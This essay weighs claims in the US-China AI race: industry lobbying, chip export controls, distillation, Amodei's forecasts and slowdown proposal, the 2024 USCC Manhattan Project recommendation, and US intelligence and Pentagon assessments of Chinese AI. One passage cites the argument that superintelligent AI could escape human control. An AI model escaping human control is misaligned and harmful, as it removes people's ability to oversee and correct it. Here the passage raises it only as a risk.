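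OpenAI's boldest forecast was about copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies had no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The government's finished plan, published in July 2025, did not mention fair use, which Georgetown Law called a surprising snub to the industry. American models were still ahead in December 2026 despite that omission, but this doesn't refute Lehane, who was describing a loss of access, not continued uncertainty. He did, however, skip the obvious middle course of companies paying for access. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the government that AI companies should negotiate licenses as other industries do, and Platformer called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if AI companies had to do so.

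In January 2025 OpenAI complained that DeepSeek might have trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. News/Media Alliance (2025), a publishers' trade group, cited that complaint in a submission asking the government to respect intellectual property. OpenAI was asking for the freedom to learn from other people's work while objecting that a competitor might have learned from its own. The cases differ because OpenAI's customers agree to terms of service that forbid using its outputs this way, but publishers and OpenAI both fear that someone will use their work to build a substitute for it.

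Platformer points out that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was well known. (Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, and that *The New York Times*, for which he co-hosts a podcast, is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI did change its position on federal regulation, however. Meyer recalls that it had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two before it sought a voluntary arrangement instead. In the meantime, DeepSeek had released R1, but the United States had also elected a president who opposed his predecessor's AI rules. The change of government is at least as plausible an explanation for OpenAI's shift as competition from China.

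#### Chips and open models

All the companies that discussed the AI Diffusion Rule wanted it revised, but they wanted different changes. The rule sorted countries into tiers, and those in the top tier could import American chips without a cap. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in that tier, which would have let them build and sell in more places. Google, a large cloud provider, complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the second tier. A buyer there could order the equivalent of up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic asked the government to lower that threshold because smugglers could exploit such orders.

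Microsoft also asked for better enforcement of the requirement that the most advanced chips go only to government-certified data centers. Smith warned that Chinese companies could otherwise rent the chips from small operators in Asia and the Middle East that asked customers few questions. Certification would have favored Microsoft over those operators, but the warning was sound. The US government acted on much the same loophole in November 2026.

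Meta's claim that open models were essential for beating China is hard to reconcile with its later decision to build a proprietary model, Muse Spark. It returned to open models in August 2026 with Glimmer, a smaller series distilled from Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In an essay at the time, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, including in training data, and asked for policies to reduce the barriers. Meta's views on what the country needs have changed with its products, but it has consistently wanted more freedom on training data.

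Meta's argument still has some merit, because America is behind China in open-weight models. But open models can also help China. Platformer notes that researchers had been caught using Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention in its submission.

In August 2026 a letter published by Microsoft (2026) proposed judging American leadership by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, rather than by "one frontier AI model." That would be a reasonable measure, and the United States looks worse by it.

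#### How much evidence the companies offered

Lehane cited surveys of parents and students but offered no test results to show how far behind China was. This seems typical. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI policy, found that industry commenters cited significantly less evidence of every type than other groups, except individuals whose comments contained little information. When businesses cited research, it was most often their own. The study concludes that industry as a whole was not overwhelming regulators with an information advantage, though a small set of organizations repeatedly introduced their own evidence.

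### Lobbying and political advertising

Written comments are a small part of how the companies try to influence policy. OpenAI publicly disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported about $24 million for 2024. The totals don't show how much the companies spent on arguments about China.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI regulation, announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it would oppose policies that help China pull ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and chip export controls. Voters can therefore hear the goal of beating China used to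 argue both for and against more AI rules.

### Amodei's argument for chip controls

Anthropic has made the most detailed case for export controls of any frontier developer. Dario Amodei published it in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, in an essay titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the controls now mattered more, although many people had taken R1 as proof that they had failed.

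He began by explaining that developers get steadily better models by spending more on training, and that they also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. They spend the savings on training even better models, so cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips. In 2024 they also began training models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. Because this method was new, a small amount of money still bought large gains, and several companies could catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model at the same time.

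On this account, DeepSeek's low costs were no surprise. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the best American models by an amount worth another factor of two:

> expected saving ≈ 4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, and Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. If that means $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, which is more than the calculation predicts. Both factors in the calculation are his guesses, but he made it easy to see where someone might disagree.

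His account of the gap was accurate. He put V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and yaroslavvb later calculated a lag of 9.8 months. He also called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated". Saying so may have weakened his case for tighter controls on China, but it also helped Anthropic, which needed to reassure customers and investors who had just heard that a Chinese start-up could match American models for $6 million.

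The rest of Amodei's argument is a forecast. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have the technology for a while, and they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

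#### How the forecast has fared

Amodei expected the controls to help American companies pull ahead in chips, and judging by Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, they did. He also predicted that the period when several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly as spending rose, but that has not happened so far. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than R1 had been. The main evidence to the contrary is CAISI's estimate of a longer gap for DeepSeek V4.

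China fell further behind in compute without clearly falling further behind in models, which is a problem for an argument that treats chips as decisive. Smuggled chips may partly explain this.

Amodei wrote that a company could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide even $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Nanos and colleagues later found signs of smuggling on this scale in public statistics, so he was right that it would be hard to hide. But the smuggling still happened, and by their unconfirmed estimate it has brought China the equivalent of about a million H100s.

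#### What changed when Anthropic wrote to the government

Five or six weeks after the essay, Anthropic made its case to the White House in stronger terms. Amodei had written that it was unclear whether an American monopoly on the most powerful AI would last, but Anthropic wrote in its submission that the controls would let the United States "maintain a durable lead". It also told the government that existing controls had "effectively constrained" rival states from achieving significant advances, though Amodei had explained how DeepSeek produced such a good model by saying it was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies.

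The two positions can be partly reconciled. Amodei also thought the controls were working, because without them all of DeepSeek's chips would have been the best ones. But the submission gave a simpler and more favorable picture of the policy than Amodei himself had.

### Distillation and the missing months

Amodei took no position in the essay on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. By July 2026, distillation was central to Anthropic's case. At the Aspen Security Forum on July 15, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

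The first figure is at the high end of the range of independent estimates. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled two days after Chhabra spoke, was about three months behind by Raschka's count. A company that wanted only to frighten its audience would have claimed a smaller gap.

His second range is twice the first, so he was in effect claiming that distillation had cut the lead in half. To support that, Anthropic would need to show that Chinese companies distilled on a large scale, how much this improved their models, and what the companies would have done otherwise.

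Some evidence supports the first of these. Chhabra said that virtually all of China's leading developers were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that helped them. The US government has made similar accusations. Anthropic can see who uses its models, so it is well placed to know. But outsiders cannot check the number, and it is a count of closed accounts, not of answers collected. A few operators who reopen accounts as fast as Anthropic closes them could produce a very high total.

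It is harder to establish how much distillation helps. The technique works, since Meta used it to build Glimmer from its own larger model. The best evidence about Chinese companies is the November 2026 report that better American defenses against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next model. Distillation mattered if Z.AI can't easily replace what it lost. But Chinese companies were also losing access to overseas chips at about the same time, which could cause delays too.

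Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without distillation, but past lags give some idea. From 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months and a maximum of 14. A typical lead of 12 to 18 months would therefore have been well above anything the United States sustained in that period. Some of those Chinese models may also have benefited from distillation, since OpenAI was already complaining about it in January 2025. Amodei credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in engineering, which suggests that its engineers would have found other ways to make progress. On the other hand, China's growing shortage of compute should have lengthened the lag, and something has been offsetting that shortage.

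So distillation probably shortened the lag, but nothing published supports doubling it. If distillation shortened the lag by six to nine months, as claimed, and American companies have now made it much harder, the lag should grow considerably during 2027. It had not begun to grow by early November 2026.

The figure was useful to Anthropic, which was urging tighter export controls as Congress prepared new bills. A lead of six to nine months might sound comfortable, but describing it as half of a larger lead suggests that the rest was stolen. Anthropic would benefit from a crackdown on distillation because it would lose fewer secrets and face weaker competitors.

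### Whether the warnings are sincere

Anthropic has been much more consistent than Nvidia. Amodei argued for stronger chip controls both before and after R1 appeared. The company asked for them in March 2025, repeated the case in April in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), and called them a crucial next step when the government published its plan in July. One would expect this consistency from a sincere belief, but Anthropic's stake also stayed the same over that period, so one cannot tell belief from interest by its record, as one could with Huang's changing statements.

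Better evidence comes from requests that would burden the company making them. Anthropic told the White House that if AI systems turn out to pose critical risks to national security, the government should require developers "like Anthropic" to test for those risks. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* asked for transparency standards for AI development, which would apply to the company too. Anthropic also conceded that R1 had no capabilities that directly threatened national security, although the model would answer most questions about biological weapons.

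Platformer offers a third explanation, besides fear of China and profit. It compares Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. The company wanted the government to take the dangers of AI seriously, and an administration that disliked talk of safety might listen to talk of national security. If so, Anthropic's worry about AI was sincere, but it emphasized China partly to suit its audience.

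#### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk. In November he set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei does not want a general pause, but a developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

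This looks like a statement against interest. A developer that sells access to the best models loses money when it has to wait, and Anthropic had filed to go public only weeks earlier. It also sits badly with the idea that the company merely wants to win a race. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December, so if Chinese developers kept going, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the lead. By Chhabra's estimate, it would use up between roughly a fifth and a half. (The real cost might be smaller, since the wait would apply to work inside a company and the lag compares models that the public can use.)

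Export controls would reduce that disadvantage by slowing China while American companies waited. Amodei's two proposals are therefore compatible. Someone who sincerely feared both China and uncontrolled AI could want both, but so could the head of a leading company who wanted the government to hold back foreign rivals with one and domestic rivals with the other.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the second view. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Large developers can afford evaluators and risk assessments whose cost might ruin a start-up. A rule that made every leading developer wait could also preserve their current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Anthropic's biggest rivals supported the idea in September, which makes it less likely that it was designed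 to benefit Anthropic alone, but all of them could gain from keeping newcomers out. Sacks also had a position to defend, since he had long argued for lighter regulation.

The details of a law would help show whether Sacks's charge is right. A law that applied only to companies spending very large amounts on training would affect Anthropic and a few others, but not start-ups. The charge would be much stronger if the law also covered small companies or people who build on open-weight models.

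## Judging the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project and the claim that China is racing to AGI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and one of its members told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The member's claim is about what China is trying to do, so model rankings can't show whether it is true. The commission's report gave no evidence that the Chinese government was racing to AGI. The evidence that several Chinese companies want to build AGI is much better, and most of it comes from outside the report.

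### The commission and its first recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and the Senate each choose three of its 12 members, so neither party has a majority. The members are not legislators, and Congress does not have to follow their advice.

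The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, makes 32 recommendations and identifies ten as the most important. The AGI program is first among the ten. The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so the program could get scarce parts ahead of other buyers.

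The commission proposed no budget or deadline. Anna Tong of Reuters noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies.

The commission's recommendation doesn't mention China. The claim that China is racing to build AGI came from Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, in comments to Reuters. Phib, who quoted those comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the US government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognized that AGI was possible, but doubted that China was racing to build it. So a person can accept the recommendation without accepting Helberg's claim.

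### What the report offers as evidence

A testable version of Helberg's claim would be that by November 2024, the Chinese government had committed money and computing power to building AGI before the United States. If the commission had evidence for this, it should be in the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), which discusses AI for about 26 pages, with some 250 endnotes. But the commission never mentions AGI in those pages.

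The table lists the passages in the chapter that come closest to supporting the claim. The commission's cited sources for these passages are China's State Council, newspapers (including the state-run *China Daily* and *Global Times*), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and research groups such as RAND, Brookings, Carnegie, the Center for Data Innovation, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

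| What the commission wrote | What it cites | What the passage supports |
|---|---|---|
| China hopes to eclipse the United States in every kind of national power | Articles from Brookings and Carnegie | A broad rivalry, in the view of American analysts |
| China aims to be a leader in AI by 2030 | The State Council's 2017 plan; Kai-Fu Lee | A wish to lead in AI generally |
| The AI+ initiative will bring digital technology into the "real economy" | Center for Data Innovation; *South China Morning Post* | An interest in applications |
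| China is investing in AI for economic growth and to "leapfrog" the United States militarily | Testimony by a CSET analyst; two CSET studies | Economic and military ambition |
| Chinese companies are trying to match American generative models, and some technologists see open-source AI as a chance to lead | *The New York Times*; RAND | Commercial competition |
| State-led investment in chips has passed $150 billion since 2014 | Economist Intelligence Unit | A drive for self-sufficiency in chips of all kinds |
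| China plans to raise its total computing power by about half from 2023 to 2025 | *China Daily*; *Global Times* | Expansion of data centers for many uses |
| The Chinese military is buying AI systems | A CSET study of contracts from 2020 | Purchases of drones, surveillance and maintenance systems |

These passages are good evidence that China wanted to be strong in AI and was spending heavily on the industries that support it. None describes a program to build AGI, a budget for one, or an official who said China had to reach AGI first.

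Some of what the commission reported in the same pages suggests that China was not in a hurry. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models in June 2024. The next month Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, complained that there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. At least 16 local governments were offering companies coupons for subsidized computing time, whereas a government racing to AGI would probably have given its scarce chips to a few developers. Developers also had the burden of preparing 20,000 to 70,000 questions to show that a model's answers were politically safe.

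The Chinese government was paying for computing infrastructure, but partly to support regional development. By mid-2024 it had put about $6.2 billion into Eastern Data Western Computing, a plan to build data centers in the western provinces, where land and energy are cheap. Other investors had put in more than $28 billion.

The commissioners may have known more than they published. They received classified briefings from the executive branch and the intelligence agencies, and they can put sensitive findings in a classified annex. We therefore can't conclude from the public report alone that they had no evidence. But nobody outside the government can check a claim that depends on secret evidence, and no commissioner publicly said that this one did.

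### Lovely's criticism and Gwern's question

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission on the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He had found only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all of them in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked why the commission had left out its evidence that China was racing, if it had solid evidence, though he didn't say that China was definitely not racing. He asked Helberg for comment and got no reply. He also pointed out that Reuters had printed Helberg's claim unchallenged in a 300-word story that far more people would read than the report.

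The technology chapter supports his main point, but he made a careless mistake about the endnotes. He said the whole report has 344, and this chapter alone has more than 600.

Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model" and referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" humans and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled the best humans would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, so the government could not tell when its program had succeeded. These mistakes are a reason to give the commission's judgment about AGI less weight, but they are not evidence about what China was doing.

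Lovely then cited the State Council's 2017 plan, which set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030. He put that at about $190 billion in current dollars, between market forecasts of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. At the exchange rate the commission used, the target is about $138 billion. Either way, it looks like a plan for ordinary industrial growth. But sales targets are a poor guide to research ambitions, and in the same plan the State Council wanted China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". The plan also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted by 2024.

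The pseudonymous writer Gwern concluded that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project" in a comment that Lovely reprinted in full. Gwern relayed what Steve Hsu, an American physicist and podcaster, had heard from investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. According to Hsu, they had no interest in an AI arms race. They were confident that if anything important happened in America, China could catch up a few years later and make more money from it. Hsu also reported that nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on training one model without explicit support from the top of the government.

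This is secondhand evidence from one man's conversations. It still deserves some weight because Hsu had been predicting for years that China would overtake the West in science and technology, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions. The comment also predates DeepSeek's R1, which changed how many people in both countries saw China's chances.

Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it won, since the first country to build AGI would prove that it was possible and give every rival a reason to hurry. Gwern supposed that America would be a year ahead, or two at most. In that time it could sabotage Chinese projects, try to get the United Nations to ban them, sell China a license, or enjoy faster economic growth until China had AGI too. The commission did not choose among these or offer a plan of its own. The question has become more pressing, because most estimates of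 China's lag in 2025 and 2026 were between about two and eight months.

A country might avoid Gwern's problem if its lead kept growing, as Amodei thinks it could, but the commission did not argue for this.

### The commissioners' defense

In early February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Axios asked two commissioners about the recommendation. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. Asked whether DeepSeek had made the matter more urgent, he said that when he first suggested the program, he had told the other members to assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was. He had also told them not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

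Kuiken was right to expect a surprise, since R1 came out only two months after the report. It can also be sensible to act before the evidence is complete when waiting could do great harm.

But Kuiken's argument would have the United States race whatever China was doing, because even if intelligence agencies found no Chinese AGI program, they might have missed one. The Air Force reasoned in much the same way about unseen Soviet missiles in 1961. Kuiken's advice not to rely on the intelligence agencies also makes it less likely that he based his proposal on secret evidence of a Chinese program.

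Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". He called the timing of DeepSeek's success "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. An advocate of the controls could reasonably say that, but DeepSeek's R1 model was evidence of what a Chinese company could do, not evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI.

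When Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than China's. His answer assumes that whoever builds AGI will be able to control it. Rendall and colleagues reject that assumption, arguing that if superintelligent AI escaped human control, it would matter little which country had built it.

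### What the commissioners could gain

Reuters described Helberg as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. A large government AI program could bring Palantir more work. But the clearest beneficiaries would be the companies the commission singled out, which build AI models, sell cloud computing and run data centers.

Helberg's job can't by itself explain the recommendation, because Kuiken proposed it and 12 members chosen by both parties approved the report. His job might help explain why he went further than the report did, but so might his beliefs. Nine months earlier, at the USCC hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which the commission drew on for its technology chapter, he said that "parity means the West is losing". He argued that because China has four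 times as many people as the United States, matching American technology and productivity could make its economy four times as large and its military perhaps four times as strong.

The arithmetic is right, but China could match American technology without matching American productivity, because its businesses would also have to put the technology to use. The commission's own report cites research suggesting that China has struggled to adopt AI on a large scale. Because Helberg counts a tie as a defeat, he would also be alarmed by any measurement showing a narrow American lead, whatever China intends.

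The commission sells nothing, but it has its own stake because it depends on Congress for money and attention. A call for a new Manhattan Project attracts more attention than a call for better data on chip exports. The commission is also required to look for risks, so it will tend to report threats even if its members are careful and have nothing to gain personally. None of this shows that Helberg was wrong about China, and his claim has to be judged on the evidence.

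### Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

#### The government

The commission's chapter omits the best public evidence that Chinese leaders have thought about AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, said in the official summary of a meeting that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of tasks. The following month Beijing's city government published measures to promote the same technology. Chinese officials were therefore discussing the subject well before the commission took it up. But the Politburo also called for attention to the risks and did not mention a race or a deadline.

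Most of what the government has published since then is about using AI, as in the AI+ initiative that Premier Li Qiang announced in March 2024. The government might keep an AGI program secret, but one on the scale of the leading American projects would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous numbers of chips, which are scarce in China.

The government's treatment of those chips is more revealing than its plans. It held up 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong, but a government that expected AGI within a year or two and was determined to have it first would have wanted every one it could get. China's leaders apparently cared more about building up their own chip industry. That priority would also make sense if they expected a long contest and feared that the United States would cut off their supply, so the decision is evidence against a sprint to AGI but not against a longer race.

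China's most capable developers also keep releasing their models' weights openly, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A government that believed AGI would bring lasting dominance would probably have stopped them. The chips and the open weights both fit the judgment of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet determined to race.

#### The companies

Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have been much more explicit than their government about pursuing AGI. In early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was now his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. That same month, Alibaba announced it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. This was a big change from the caution Hsu had described months earlier.

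These statements are also a kind of claim about the gap, and the people who make them have an interest in doing so. Talk of AGI attracts investors and researchers, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing that AI developers need. Much of its $53 billion investment will serve ordinary customers, but the company is still committing substantial money as well as making statements. The rush for overseas computing power in 2026 also suggests that Chinese developers wanted to train bigger models and could not get enough chips at home.

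The Chinese government could turn the companies' ambitions into a national effort, since it has more power over them than Washington has over American companies. Signs of this would include an order to share chips among a few developers, a ban on publishing the weights of the best models, or a state budget for a project whose stated goal is AGI. A sudden decision to let companies import all the American chips they could buy would be another sign, though it would also have a commercial explanation.

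On the evidence up to December 2026, Helberg's claim is true of some Chinese companies but unproven for the Chinese government. Competition from Chinese companies requires good American companies, which the United States already has. A secret Chinese state program would be a much better argument for the government program the commission proposed.

### Who built the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that American actors largely created the story of a race with China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he contends that the story had little basis in Chinese policy when it began, and that the real race to AGI was mostly among American companies. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he considers the fear behind the story plausible, namely that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.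 But he doubts that China was competing for that advantage, and he worries that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, is one of the best-known American advocates of a race. In June 2024 he published a long essay arguing that the free world had to build superintelligence first. He expected China to be a formidable opponent, but even he described its entry as still to come: "[i]f and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". Five months later Helberg told Reuters that the race was on, and the commission's report contains no indication of what had changed.

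Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a second paper in April 2026, on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. One co-author, Shakeel Hashim, edits the magazine Transformer, which has published a similar argument about Silicon Valley and Washington, so the paper and the magazine are not independent sources.

The history is less one-sided than this argument suggests, because American companies did not create China's wish to catch up. The commission reports that Chinese commentators had their own "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when a Google program beat China's top player at the board game Go. The State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI two months later, more than five years before ChatGPT. The plan was about AI in general, though, so it doesn't show that China was racing to AGI.

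Chinese companies are a bigger problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. By late 2026 several of them had said AGI was their goal, and the best were only a few months behind the frontier. His claim that the race is mostly among American companies is hard to defend when a Beijing start-up can reach third place in the world. His argument explains how the story began better than it describes the competition now.

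Both sides may also be right about different periods. American officials may have exaggerated China's interest in AGI in 2024, and may then have increased it with export controls and talk of a Manhattan Project. But R1's success probably raised Chinese ambitions at least as much, and DeepSeek's leaders were pursuing AGI before the commission made its recommendation.

### What became of the recommendation

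Congress did not take up the proposal quickly. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still circulating the report among lawmakers and administration officials, and Congress was occupied with the budget. That week Kuiken co-chaired a hearing on Chinese industrial policy titled "Who Is Winning?", which the USCC published as *Made in China 2025* (2025).

The government adopted the comparison to the Manhattan Project more than the 2024 plan itself. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. His order did not make AGI the program's goal.

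The commission published its next annual report the same month. Its leading recommendations no longer included the AGI program, and one of them was a national "Quantum First" goal for quantum computing by 2030. The omission is weak evidence that the commission changed its mind about the AGI program, because it takes up new subjects every year.

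## Judging what defense bodies, officials and contractors say

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can see evidence about China that companies and think tanks cannot, so many people give their claims extra weight. But outsiders can check only what officials explain in public, which is not much. Officials have given Chinese AI more attention since 2023, but none of the annual judgments compared below includes an estimate of how many months behind China is.

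### Official judgments from 2023 to 2026

Congress requires two annual reports that deal with Chinese AI. One, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the intelligence agencies' joint view of threats to the United States. The other, from the Pentagon, describes China's military power.

US intelligence agencies said little about Chinese AI at first. Erickson (2023), in *ODNI’s “Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community”*, reprinted that year's main passages on China, which mention AI in only one line, under influence operations. The China chapter of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) lists AI among five technologies Beijing was prioritizing. The agencies were much more definite about China's goals in the next edition, ODNI (2025), and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a separate section on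 AI.

The Pentagon's emphasis changed too. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes a passage from the 2024 edition about the use of generative AI to make convincing propaganda. In the next edition, Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), officials compared the two countries' models. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

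| Report | China's position in AI | Stated confidence | Evidence given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI 2023, in Erickson | "Rapidly expanding and improving" its AI | None | None |
| ODNI 2024 | AI is a priority; no comparison of models | None | A state-owned company's plan to put $13.7 billion into several industries, including AI |
| Pentagon 2024, in DefenseScoop | Companies are developing generative AI | None | Names of companies; Chinese military writings |
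| ODNI 2025 | Has a strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030" | "Almost certainly" | A boom in new Chinese models, without figures |
| Department of War 2025 | Has "narrowed the performance gap" with leading American models | None | No test results |
| ODNI 2026 | The "most capable competitor"; America has the "leading position" | None | None |

In the agencies' standard vocabulary, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. They dropped the phrase in 2026 and wrote that China "aims to displace" the United States by 2030. China's State Council had published its 2030 goal in 2017, so the agencies didn't need secret sources to know about it, and the firmer wording may not reflect growing certainty. The statement also covers only China's aim, not how close China is to achieving it.

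The official statements about China's position are true but vague. Calling China the "most capable competitor" means only that it is in second place, which independent tests support. The Pentagon's claim that the gap narrowed during 2024 is also plausible, but it was a year out of date when it appeared in late December 2025, and a reader could not tell from it whether the remaining gap was two months or two years.

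Some of the narrower rankings look less reliable. According to Fox News, the Pentagon said in an earlier report that China led the world in natural language processing, the branch of AI that includes chatbots. In the 2025 edition, it said American language models were leading. Without the underlying measurements, readers can't tell whether the United States overtook China or the Pentagon was judging different things, such as software for understanding Chinese speech.

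None of these passages contains a dissent either, so a reader of the public reports on AI cannot tell whether any agency raised or lowered the joint judgment. The secret estimates of 1961 did show such a disagreement, with the Air Force's number far above the Army's and Navy's.

#### Weapons and chips

The Pentagon gave far more detail about Chinese weapons and chips than about AI models, and much of it was reassuring. At China's main air show in 2024, manufacturers advertised drones and aircraft with AI features. Department of War officials judged these features to be either aspirations or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications". Many of the unmanned systems still needed people to program fixed targets in advance or to fly them remotely.

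People often treat a gap in AI models as a military gap. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield because armed forces need years to absorb new technology. That is a good argument, but the article also claims that China could put its technology industry to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would have to pass a bill first. The Pentagon's description of China's weapons does not support this claim, and neither does General Shanahan's testimony that the two militaries were having much the same trouble adopting AI.

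Pentagon officials wrote that a shortage of advanced chips was still holding back China's AI industry in 2024. They reported that DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They gave no source for either figure. SemiAnalysis had published the same estimate of DeepSeek's stockpile in January 2025, so the Pentagon may have been repeating a private company's number rather than independently confirming it.

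### What the Pentagon and the agencies could gain

A defense department that wants money has a reason to make a rival country look strong. The Pentagon was spending on AI. In December 2025 it introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI tools, starting with Google's Gemini, and said it would add models from Elon Musk's xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly.

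Yet the Pentagon's account of Chinese AI doesn't read like a bid for money. Officials who wanted to frighten Congress would not have called China's military AI modest. The account also gives no figure for the gap between US and Chinese models, although several alarming estimates were available. According to The Cipher Brief, the budget did not follow the strategy anyway.

Pentagon officials may have had a different interest in 2025, which was to avoid sounding alarmed about China. In the preface to that year's report, they praised relations with China and said the president sought "a stable peace, fair trade, and respectful relations". Two weeks before the report came out, Trump had said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. A warning that Chinese military AI was close to America's would have embarrassed him. The officials may simply have been accurate, but a reader who expects the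 Pentagon always to exaggerate, as the Air Force did in 1961, would miss the possibility that it was under pressure to do the opposite.

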